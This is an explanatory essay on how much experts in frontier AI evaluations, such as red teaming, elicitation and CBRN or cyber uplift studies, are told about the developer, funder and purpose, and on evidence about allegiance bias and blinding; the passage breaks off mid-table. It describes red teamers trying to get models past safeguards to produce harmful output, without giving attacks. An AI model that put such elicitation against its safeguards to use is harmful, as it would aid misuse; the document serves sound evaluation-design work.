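# What experts in frontier AI evaluations should be told about the developer, the model and the purpose

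## What experts do in AI evaluations and what can be hidden from them

A frontier AI evaluation tests what one of the most capable AI models can do, how it behaves under attack, or how much it helps its users. Engineers can run many of these tests alone, but they usually can't judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory. AI developers, government institutes and contractors therefore recruit experts in virology, chemistry, cybersecurity or mathematics, who may know little about AI. Organisers differ in how much they tell these experts. One expert may know the company, the exact model and how the results will be used, while another sees only a task and a pay rate.

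A study from Amazon is a fair example of the work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some wrote with the help of a pre-release AI model, some used only internet search, and others started with search and revised with the model on a second day. A panel of 67 specialists then scored the plans. At least two technical experts and two people with a background in terrorism research, policing, intelligence or the military read each plan, and an extra reader joined when the scores were too far apart. None of the readers knew which plans came from people with AI help.

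A virologist invited to join such a panel would be asked to mark each step of a plan for accuracy and completeness, then estimate the chance that the plan would cause at least 100 casualties, its goal. The organisers have a good reason not to tell her which plans had AI help, because her expectations of AI could raise or lower her marks. That reason doesn't justify withholding everything else about the job. Amazon used the findings to produce adversarial training data (examples of attacks from which a model learns to resist them) and update its content filters, then ran the test again. The virologist might well approve of this use, or she might not want to help improve a commercial product, but she can only make that choice if somebody tells her about it.

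### Red teaming, uplift studies and elicitation

Red teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful or unwanted behaviour. The term came from military war games by way of cybersecurity, and CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds it less clearly defined in AI than in either of those fields. Typically an expert is told what the model should not do and tries different prompts to make it do so. A prompt that works proves the model has a weakness, but failing to find one proves little. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this with outside experts. The company chooses the fields to cover and the version of the model to test, which can be anything from an early snapshot without safeguards to the released product. Red teamers record each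 prompt with the model's reply and a rating of the risk. Their instructions may describe the model "to the extent appropriate", so OpenAI decides how much they are told.

A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). All but one were randomised trials that compared at least two groups, called arms. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a large uplift study in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One arm had only the internet, and the other also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the AI arm 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6%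 in the internet arm, which is not a significant difference. Those models are now far behind the best ones. Participants could see which arm they were in and whose models they were using, but the people who assessed their results did not know which arm they were in.

Some trials compare one AI model with another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial that compared a pre-launch version of a model called Beam with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as help for a novice planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The report concludes that neither model gave material help, though results from 20 people, with one large outlier, barely support that conclusion, and arguably don't. Because everyone in a trial like this has an AI model, the organisers could in principle hide which one each person is using. If half the participants had no model, the organisers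 couldn't hide who was in which group.

Capability elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give, so that a test does not understate what it can do. One developer's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, lists careful prompting, further training and access to tools among the methods. A chemist can help by spotting a nearly right answer and knowing which follow-up question would fix it. Elicitation differs from red teaming in its aim, though people often use the terms interchangeably, as CSET points out. A red teamer usually wants to get past the safeguards, while an elicitor wants peak performance and may work with the safeguards off. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by an international group of researchers, treats elicitation as necessary for assessing some hazards.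 It adds that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, so an elicitor may learn something that the organisers want to keep secret.

### Five jobs for an expert

An expert in these projects may be an attacker, a study participant, a grader, an author of test questions, or someone whose score is compared with the model's. Attackers do the red teaming, and elicitation fits most naturally with that role.

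Participants are the people whose performance a study measures. In misuse studies they are often novices. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers, who can't recruit real terrorists, used students, professionals and domain experts as stand-ins.

Graders judge work produced by other people or by a model. The Amazon panel did this for a safety study, but grading is also a large business. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes companies that contract lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade models' answers. One of them, Handshake, has annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training. A doctor may do exactly the same work when grading an answer for a safety test as when grading one to train the next model.

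Some experts write questions that others use to test models, and those questions can later be used to test people as well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study of novices using chatbots that included eight sets of questions and tasks, among them the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of expert-level virology. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the written and multiple-choice material over two months.

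The comparison expert takes the same test as the model so that the developer can report whether its model does better or worse than human specialists. Paskov and colleagues distinguish this kind of human baseline from a control group, which is meant to show the effect of AI within one study. A baseline gives readers a reference point across studies and over time.

One person often does two of these jobs. OpenAI's red teamers, for example, attack the model and also rate the risk of its output. This is efficient, but it limits what anyone can hide from them, because people who have attacked a model know where the output they are grading came from. NIST, the US standards agency, defines separate roles in its ARIA evaluation programme for field testers, model testers and the assessors who judge the output.

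### What organisers can leave out

Seven facts about a project matter here.

- The developer, meaning the company that built the model. In the Beam trial there were two, and a person with strong feelings about either had a reason to try harder with one model than with the other.
- The funder, who may be somebody else. Constantin (2026), in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots*, relays a WIRED investigation into a Meta project. Hundreds of contractors posed as teenagers and sent prompts about suicide, drugs and sex to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. A worker could see whose chatbot was on the screen and would have learnt nothing from that about who was paying. The funder also became the sore point with FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, not all of whose authors knew that OpenAI had paid for it.
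- The model and its version. Sometimes the organisers don't know this either. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version.
- The study arm from which a piece of work came, or in which a participant sits.
- The purpose, which could be a safety test, marketing or the production of training data. CSET notes that commercial developers may care mostly about product safety when they red-team, while national security bodies look for harm on the scale of a society.
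- The deployment or customer: where the model will run and who wants the work. In The Wall Street Journal's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), a scholar named Kittel describes a contract from Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. She read it as giving an unspecified Mercor client royalty-free rights to her existing and future papers. When she asked for changes, an AI assistant called Melvin emailed her a refusal. Mercor's position is that the terms cover only material a worker chooses to use on a project.
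- Later reuse. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI took prompts from red teamers as seeds, had GPT-4 generate many more like them, and built automatic tests for its image generator DALL-E 3 from the result.

In the table, "result" means that knowing the fact could change what the expert produces, and "decision" means that it could change whether the expert agrees to take part. The entries are judgements about how each job works, not measurements.

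| Fact | Attacker | Participant | Grader | Question author | Comparison expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | both | both | both | decision | decision |
| Funder | both | decision | both | both | decision |
| Model and version | both | result | result | result | neither |
| Study arm | neither | result | result | neither | neither |
| Purpose | both | both | both | both | both |
| Deployment or customer | both | decision | decision | decision | decision |
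| Later reuse | decision | decision | decision | decision | decision |

Knowing about the model can improve an expert's work. An attacker who knows the model's safeguards will probably attack it better, whereas the same knowledge may only prejudice a grader. The version also matters to an attacker deciding whether to take part, because a model without safeguards can produce nastier material, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that such work can cause psychological harm.

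The study arm is easy to justify hiding from a grader, because doing so removes a bias and withholds almost nothing the grader would need in order to refuse the work. Knowing the facts in the last two rows, the customer's name and any plan for reuse, seems unlikely to distort anyone's work, and an attacker may need to know where a model will run in order to test it sensibly. But either fact might put an expert off taking part. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews to describe contributors who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and the chance. The parallel between volunteer moderators of online communities and paid virologists is loose, but the reluctance seems likely to carry over. An organiser who wants to hide these two facts therefore needs a reason other than accuracy. Whether to hide the developer, the funder and the purpose is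 harder to decide, since knowing them can both bias an expert and inform a refusal.

### Blinding, confidentiality and deception

Blinding means withholding specified information from a person in a study because it could bias their behaviour or judgement. It therefore targets a named bias and ends at a set time. Hong and colleagues registered their statistical analysis plan before unblinding, which is when the analysts learn who was in which arm, so that knowledge could no longer bias the plan.

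Commercial confidentiality protects the client but does not make a result more accurate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. That can be reasonable, and CSET acknowledges that companies have understandable motives, including security, for not publishing how they test. But this confidentiality can last indefinitely. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees did not expect three of their 16 studies ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

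Withholding information can both prevent bias and protect commercial interests, as when a grader is not told the name of an unreleased model. The bias reason ends once the scores are in, while the commercial reason may last until launch or indefinitely. An organiser who withholds a name "to avoid bias" should be able to say whose judgement it would distort and when the expert will be told. If the expert will never be told, the secrecy probably serves the client.

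It also matters how the organiser keeps the secret. Incomplete disclosure leaves out some facts without stating anything false. Suppose an invitation says that an AI company is paying for the study and will be named when the grading ends. An expert who accepts those terms has agreed to authorised concealment, and naming the company is part of the debriefing, in which organisers tell participants what they withheld and why. Naming a university as the sponsor when a company is paying is deception. If the invitation is a letter on university paper that never mentions money, every sentence in it may be true, but most readers will still conclude that the university is paying. That counts as incomplete disclosure, though an expert who later found out would probably see little difference between it and deception. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends telling people how a project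 will use their data, and following the practices of research ethics boards even where no board has authority. A contractor hiring graders may well be outside any board's authority.

The phrase "double-blind AI evaluation" can mislead. In a double-blind drug trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. In AI in 2026, the phrase usually means that the developer can't see the test prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum use it this way in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind pilot. The evaluators in that pilot knew they were testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as OpenMined, which made the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. "Mutual privacy", a term in the title of *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary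 for effective external evaluation* (2025), is a better name for this arrangement. Tests with human raters still use the older sense of "blind". For example, VentureBeat uses "blind testing" to describe tests by the research company Prolific in which people compare chatbots without knowing who made them.

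## Evidence that knowing the client or the source changes expert judgement

### Four routes to a biased score

Suppose a virologist agrees to mark attack plans for an AI developer. High marks for plans written with the model's help suggest that the model is dangerous and may delay its release, while low marks suggest that it is safe. What she knows about the job could bias her marks in four ways.

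Allegiance bias is the drift of an expert's judgement towards the side that hired them. The virologist will tend to mark too low if the developer hires her and she thinks it wants to release the model, and too high if a government institute hires her and she thinks it wants to uncover dangers. This can happen even when she is sincerely trying to be fair.

A source's reputation affects how an expert reads its work. If a model she admires writes a vague passage, she may assume it left out the obvious, as an expert would, but she may take the same passage from an unknown company's model as a mistake. She then scores the admired model too high for accuracy, which makes it seem more dangerous than it is. A company's reputation for caution could lead her to underrate the danger, if she assumes its staff would have caught anything serious.

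An expectancy effect comes from what a person expects a tool to do. A grader who believes that AI turns novices into experts will find more merit in plans she knows came from the AI arm, and the measured uplift will be too large. A sceptic's marks will make the uplift too small. Participants' expectations can also change how they use the tool.

Experts can score strategically, whoever is paying them. An expert who wants the model restricted can deliberately rate its help as more dangerous than she believes it is, or as less dangerous if she wants it released. Hiding the study arm solves only part of this problem. A grader who can't tell which plans had AI help can't widen the gap between the arms, but she can still overstate the danger of every plan. That would leave the difference between the arms roughly intact, unless the scores piled up at the top of the scale, but it would distort her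 estimate of the chance that a given plan would kill people.

Deliberate shading of scores is hard to study because experts who do it will also try to hide it. Experts' convictions do at least affect which jobs they take, according to a survey by Neal described in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024). Of 206 American forensic psychologists, 9% would take death penalty cases only for the defence, and 20% refused such cases altogether. Those who supported the death penalty less were more likely to refuse to work for the prosecution. The survey covered the choice of clients rather than scoring, but the same kind of choice could tilt a panel of experts in an AI evaluation before any of them marks a plan.

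### Working for one side

The best experiment on allegiance comes from forensic psychology. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from the same case files, but falsely led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts trained on two standard rating instruments and returned three weeks later to meet a real lawyer. He told them that a large case was under way and gave a 15-minute pep talk to suit the side he claimed to represent. Only four of the 108 guessed that the case was fictitious.

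The prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did on a psychopathy checklist, where 30 points is the usual threshold for considering someone dangerous. Short reports significant differences of 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.85 means that the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. Murrie's team also paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial would. According to Pacific Standard, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, whereas ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

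The other instrument, the Static-99R, gave smaller differences, from 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations, and Short reports that these were not statistically significant. This is probably because the Static-99R mostly records facts such as age and past convictions, whereas the psychopathy checklist asks for opinions on traits such as remorse. If so, graders of attack plans should be less affected by allegiance when they check whether the steps are in a workable order than when they estimate the chance of 100 casualties.

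This experiment is convincing because it assigned experts to sides at random. In real trials lawyers choose their experts, so a gap between the two sides may only show that lawyers hire experts whose views already suit their case. An earlier study of 23 real trials, reported by Short, found a gap of 1.03 standard deviations but could not tell whether it came from lawyers' choices or from experts favouring the side that hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that they ran the experiment to separate these explanations, and the gap remained under random assignment. Not every expert leaned towards the supposed client. Those who did were unlikely to notice, since the follow-up surveys suggested that experts knew about allegiance in general but failed to recognise their own.

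The effect also seems to depend on the case being doubtful. Murrie's team gave some experts an extra file on an offender with very few signs of psychopathy, and the two sides had less room to differ on that file. Short describes a study by McAuliff and Arter in which 25 experts read a police interview with a child. The allegiance effect was large (0.84 standard deviations on one measure), and it was clearest when the interview was not blatantly flawed. Graders of attack plans will probably agree on the hopeless ones whoever is paying. The risk of bias is in the middling plans, which are also the most likely to determine whether a model crosses a developer's danger threshold.

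Telling experts to be impartial may not be enough. In Short's experiment, 38 people read a police interrogation along with material from the defence, and some also read about an expert witness's duty to the court. Reading about this duty didn't reduce their allegiance, although a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

Hiding the client from experts, the obvious remedy, did not make them more accurate in the one direct test cited here. In *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015) gave members of scientific societies a made-up criminal case and collected 580 usable answers. A third of the respondents thought they were working for the prosecution and a third for the defence, while the rest didn't know which side had hired them. All estimated the probability that a defendant had used a stairwell, given that recognition software had placed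 him there. Of every 1,000 people in the building, 100 used the stairs, and the software correctly flagged 99 of them. It also wrongly flagged 99 of the other 900, so the right answer was 50%.

The prosecution's experts gave answers 3.7 percentage points further from 50% than the defence's experts. The blinded experts fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. This is weak evidence against blinding. Among people who answered without help, 88% got the calculation wrong, so difficulty with probability may have hidden any effect of loyalty to a client. Wong and colleagues also measured only the distance from 50%, so a prosecution expert who erred towards guilt counted the same as one who erred towards innocence, even though allegiance would affect the direction of the error. Still, the result is a useful warning that hiding the client won't make up for a panel's lack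 of skill at the task.

### Famous names and funding labels

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured how an author's name affects reviewers. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The main comparison uses 313 reviews from people who had accepted the invitation before seeing any name, so that Smith's name could not attract more of his admirers.

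| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Early-career researcher | 65% | 10% |

These are very large differences for identical text. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the information as newer and the conclusions as better supported, so asking separate questions did not prevent the bias. But this was one paper with one exceptionally famous author, and the effect of a lesser name is probably smaller. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate abstracts that carried a high-status or lower-status country and university, and found little evidence that this status affected the ratings.

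Company names also have some effect. The research review *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see the authors' identities were more likely than blinded reviewers to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. This is a guess, but a developer's name may affect judgement more like Smith's than like a university's, because a few AI developers are very well known and many experts have firm opinions about them.

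Disclosing a name also changes who takes part. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, 39% of those who replied to an invitation naming Smith agreed to review the paper, against 31% when the invitation named no author. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it judged it less harshly than those who learnt his name afterwards, which partly offset the bias against him. An AI developer that names itself in the invitation is likely to get a different panel from one that doesn't, because some experts will decline and the rest may view it more favourably.

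A funder's name can change how experts judge a study, even when they don't work for the funder. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes an experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), who gave 269 doctors summaries of trials of made-up drugs. The funder was listed as a large drug company, listed as the US National Institutes of Health, or left out. The trials also varied in rigour. The doctors recognised good methods, but at the same level of rigour they found the company-funded trials less credible and were less inclined to act on them.

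So the label made judgements less favourable to the funder, whereas Murrie's experts tended to favour theirs. An expert who is paid by an AI company but distrusts AI companies could be biased in both directions, and it's hard to say which bias would be stronger.

Other doctors barely reacted to the label. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a randomised study in which Dutch psychiatrists found a trial of a fictitious drug equally credible with and without a note that industry had paid for it. They were more critical when the trial's result was positive. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes a similar trial with general practitioners, which found no evidence that the label had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions. Funding labels may affect some doctors in some settings, but the effect is not dependable.

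The Incidental Economist points out that some suspicion of a company's research could be rational, because a reader can't see whether the company withheld data or left unfavourable trials unpublished. That reason is weaker for a grader who can read the whole attack plan. If she marks it according to her opinion of the company, and a regulator who knows who paid then discounts the result again, they have counted the same suspicion twice.

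### What clinical trials show about expectation

Medicine has the most data on expectancy, because researchers can compare trials that hid the treatment with trials that didn't. In the MetaBLIND project, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) made this comparison separately for the blinding of patients, of the staff who treated them and of the people who assessed the outcomes. Their paper, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no evidence of an average difference in the estimated treatment effect for any of these groups.

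This seriously challenges the usual case for blinding, and the researchers accept that blinding may matter less than people believe. But they also give reasons for doubt. Their estimates were imprecise, and a trial that hides the treatment probably differs from an open one in other ways, such as its budget or the care its staff took, which could mask an effect of blinding. They asked for someone to repeat the study and advised researchers to keep blinding trials in the meantime.

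A fairer comparison has blinded and unblinded assessors judge outcomes within the same trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies that made this comparison, covering 83 trials. It divided the odds ratio (a measure of how much the treatment changed the odds of an outcome) from unblinded assessors by the one from blinded assessors, so a result below 1 means that the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The result was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). One further study, of outcomes measured on a scale, found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 0.2 standard deviations. Pitre and colleagues rate this evidence as moderately certain, and their evidence on blinding patients as less certain.

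The kind of outcome may also matter. Recording a death takes little judgement, but an assessor's hopes can affect whether a patient seems less anxious. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives a ratio of 1.01, meaning no effect, when it pools all kinds of outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes that depend on judgement, the ratio is 0.64, but this comes from a single study with a wide interval (0.43 to 0.96). *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* found no clear difference in bias between types of outcome. It also concluded that a lack of blinding can bias results for subjective outcomes by an unpredictable amount in either direction.

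MetaBLIND may have found an average bias near zero partly because hopeful assessors exaggerated the effects of some treatments and sceptical ones played down others, which would cancel out across hundreds of trials. The organisers of a single AI evaluation can't rely on errors cancelling out, because their whole panel may share the same expectations.

Most of this research concerns benefits, while many AI evaluations try to measure harm. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* examined side effects and found a ratio of 0.68 for trials in which participants knew what they were taking, so harms apparently looked smaller in those trials. Overstating a benefit and understating a harm both make the drug look better, so people may well be protecting a treatment they favour as much as seeing what they expect.

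### Robertson's blinded experts

Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, proposed that courts adopt the scientific practice of blinding. A party to a lawsuit would pay an intermediary to find a qualified expert, who would give an opinion without knowing which side had asked for it. Robertson was thinking mainly of medical malpractice cases.

Hiding the client would achieve little if lawyers could still pick an expert whose views they knew. Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, notes that of the doctors who testified often in one kind of birth-injury case, only 21% testified about equally often for each side. Under his rules, the intermediary chooses the expert, for example at random from a list of competent people. A party that dislikes the opinion can keep it private and hire an ordinary expert instead. But if it uses a favourable blinded opinion in court,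 it must reveal every other blinded opinion it obtained on the same question, so it can't ask ten blinded experts and show the jury only the one who agreed.

In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial. Calling a blinded expert roughly doubled a side's odds of a favourable verdict and changed the damages by more than $100,000. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) extended the work to a criminal case, in which a blinded expert helped the defence but not the prosecution.

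Both tests measured how much people trust blinded experts, not whether those experts are right. Wong and colleagues' experiment tested accuracy and had a null result. A developer that advertised a panel of blinded experts might therefore win more trust than the evidence supports. A contractor that hides its client's name also adopts only one part of Robertson's scheme. If the client can still choose the panel and publish only the results it likes, the blinded scores could mislead readers as badly as unblinded ones.

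### What carries over to AI evaluation

No one in these experiments was asked to judge whether an AI model was dangerous. The closest match is between Murrie's experts and the graders on a panel like Amazon's, since both are paid to score written files on a set scale and use a good deal of judgement. The main difference is that a court case has two declared sides, so Murrie's experts knew which answer the lawyer wanted, while a virologist may have to guess whether her client hopes for a high score or a low one. Developers want safe models, but a team testing for capabilities may be pleased to find some. Allegiance should produce weaker and less uniform errors when experts are unsure which result the client wants. On the other hand, Murrie's experts met the lawyer for only 15 minutes, while a contractor's graders may depend on the same client for months of further work.

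Hiding the study arm from graders has the best support. In the same trials, assessors who knew the treatment gave different results from those who didn't, and the arm is easier to hide in a text file than in a patient. The case for hiding the developer's name from graders is reasonable but rests mostly on evidence about one famous economist. The evidence on hiding the funder is mixed. Murrie's result supports doing so for the sake of accuracy, but in two trials doctors hardly reacted to a funding label.

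The analogy is much weaker for red teamers. A red teamer's prompt either gets past the safeguards or doesn't, and a colleague can run it again to check. Bias would mainly affect effort. Someone who hopes the model will pass may stop after 20 attempts instead of 200, and nobody will see the attacks they didn't try. The experiments on forensic experts, reviewers and doctors measured what people concluded, not how hard they worked. The same problem applies to question authors, because one who dislikes the funder might write duller questions.

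A developer or institute could measure allegiance in its own graders at little cost. It could give every grader the same plans, tell a random third that a developer had commissioned the work and another third that a government institute had, and tell the rest nothing. If both bodies had commissioned it, both statements would be true. Murrie's team had to deceive its experts, and Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that forensic psychologists would probably never believe him or Murrie again. Huber and colleagues first asked reviewers for consent, telling them that their reports would form part of a scientific study but not explaining the design, and 81% agreed to go on.

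## How blinding works in human uplift studies

Graders can stay blind to the study arm only if nothing reveals it. A participant may mention a chatbot in her notes, for example, or one arm's samples may always reach the laboratory in the afternoon. Organisers of uplift studies have found ways to remove many of these clues, but participants nearly always know whether they are using an AI model.

### Codes, couriers and mixed batches

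The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site, is a good model for other uplift studies. An independent statistician assigned the 153 novices to the two arms using a program that took random numbers from a public NIST service. The team had registered in advance when it would take those numbers, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. The statistician then uploaded the list to the trial's database, which hid it from the staff.

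Each participant had a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf" for everyday use and a secret code such as WZQZ for handing in samples. The arms worked in separate spaces, so anyone who saw Wise Wolf at work could tell which arm she was in, but not which samples were hers. Two coordinators, the "sample couriers", collected the samples. They knew who was in which arm, but had no part in designing the study, assessing the samples or analysing the data. The team mixed samples from both arms into batches before testing them, so that a sample's time of arrival gave no clue to its arm.

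Instruments did most of the assessing. For example, an automated counter measured how many cells were alive, and a sequencing service read the DNA that participants had assembled. This left little room for an assessor's expectations to affect the result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) also recommends measurements, such as a sample's optical density, over an observer's note of "a high yield". But the paper's own pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows that instruments aren't enough. Five employees had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. A mass spectrometer checked whether they had made the right protein, but experts helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a prompt. An expert who suggests a prompt knows which arm the participant is in, and could help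 one arm more than the other. Three people in the AI arm and one in the internet arm finished at the first attempt, but the pilot was too small to show much either way.

Blinding also protected the Active Site analysis. After the laboratory work ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little DNA to reach it. They made this change, and wrote their analysis plan and code, before they learnt who was in which arm, so they could not pick the threshold that gave the result they wanted.

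The trial found no significant difference in how many people completed the core tasks. The AI arm had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and came closest to a significant advantage in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). An analysis added afterwards estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. Very few people finished the core tasks, and the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

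In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI arm and 12% of the internet arm would complete the tasks. Assessors who shared those expectations and knew which arm each participant was in might well have judged unclear results in the AI arm's favor. Blinding makes it hard to attribute the null result, or the small advantages in single tasks, to assessor bias.

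### Taking the chatbot out of written plans

Unlike a tube of cells, a written attack plan can show by its style that the writer had AI help. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues therefore had to remove signs of that help from the text. Participants filled in a structured form in the first person and the future tense ("I will acquire..."). Facilitators checked each plan at the end of the session and deleted phrases such as "the LLM told me". The plans then went through another check before they reached the graders.

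The facilitators had more opportunity to bias the results than Active Site's couriers, who only carried samples. They sat with the participants, so they presumably knew who had the model, and they checked whether each plan was complete. If they pressed one group harder than another to fill gaps, the plans would differ before any grader saw them. Gupta and colleagues don't suggest that this happened, but blind grading couldn't detect it.

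Amazon used model blinding and developer blinding for participants who had the model. They didn't know which model they were using, and it appeared on their screens as "FarSite", an alias meant to hide both the system and its developer. Amazon also used arm blinding for graders.

Amazon called the gain from writing a plan with the model from the start "generative" uplift, and the gain from using it to revise a plan written on the first day "revisionist" uplift. The revisers had four more hours in the second session, and no comparison group revised without the model, so some of the improvement could come from a second look at the plan rather than from the AI. Blinding the graders cannot separate these two causes, because they would score the better plan higher in either case.

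### Why there is no placebo chatbot

A drug trial can give half its patients a placebo that looks like the drug. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, had no equivalent because, according to the paper, no placebo for a language model exists. Participants would soon see through a chatbot that gave empty answers. Plausible but wrong answers might fool them, but would also make them do worse than they would with no chatbot, so the trial would overstate the benefit of the real one.

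*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests a partial substitute for blinding, in which the control group would use an interface with the same layout but with the AI features switched off. This prevents researchers from mistaking the effect of a better-designed interface for the effect of the model, but participants would still notice that the AI was missing.

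In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with AI and without it. Someone who has just had a chatbot's help may not try as hard on the next task without one. Bias in the grading was less of a concern than in the Amazon study, because most of the question sets had fixed answers, and the staff who collected the data couldn't see the unpublished ones. AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Expectation may explain part of that rise, but probably not most of it, because optimism might make a novice search the internet for longer but wouldn't teach them much virology.

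The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described the same difficulty. Participants talk to the AI throughout the task, so organisers often can't hide it, and the results may reflect what people expect of AI as well as what it can do. The interviewees discussed blinding assessors or analysts as a partial remedy, but this doesn't change what participants expect. Paskov and colleagues leave open whether these expectations are a distortion that studies should remove or a normal part of using AI.

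Whether to blind participants depends on the purpose of the study. A study of how much danger a release would add should include the effect of participants' expectations, because real attackers have expectations too. If the study is meant to find out which model is more capable, it should try to exclude that effect.

A trial of cyberattack skills shows how hard it is to separate expectancy effects from real uplift. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI tools in a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. On the easiest attack, AI access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5, though the study's estimates for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions,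 which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. If people kept going because they expected to succeed with the AI's help, their persistence was partly an expectancy effect, but it would also make a real attacker more dangerous.

Expectations can also change during a study. In Active Site's study, participants with AI knew which three companies made the models, chose freely among them, and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it (the internet arm) became more convinced that it would have helped. A one-day study would have missed these changes. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, which is some evidence that the internet arm didn't give up.

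### Which biases cancel out

A simple model shows what blind graders can and can't correct:

score = quality + arm bias + developer bias + noise

Quality is the score that a fair and perfectly careful expert would give. Arm bias is what a grader adds or takes off because she believes the plan came from a particular arm. Developer bias is what she adds or takes off because of her opinion of the company whose model is being tested. Noise is everything else that pushes some scores up and others down, such as tiredness.

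To measure uplift, the analyst subtracts the internet arm's average score from the AI arm's:

measured uplift = true uplift + difference in arm bias + difference in developer bias + noise

Graders who can't tell which arm of the study a plan came from can't favour either arm. They may still know who the developer is, but if distrust of the developer leads them to add the same amount to every plan's score, the difference between the two arms' average scores doesn't change.

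Under Amazon's rules, a difference between arms counts as material only if it is at least 10% of the scale. Graders scored accuracy on an 11-point scale, so if the points run from 0 to 10, the difference must be at least one point. The scores below are invented.

| Graders | Internet arm | AI arm | Difference | At least one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | No |
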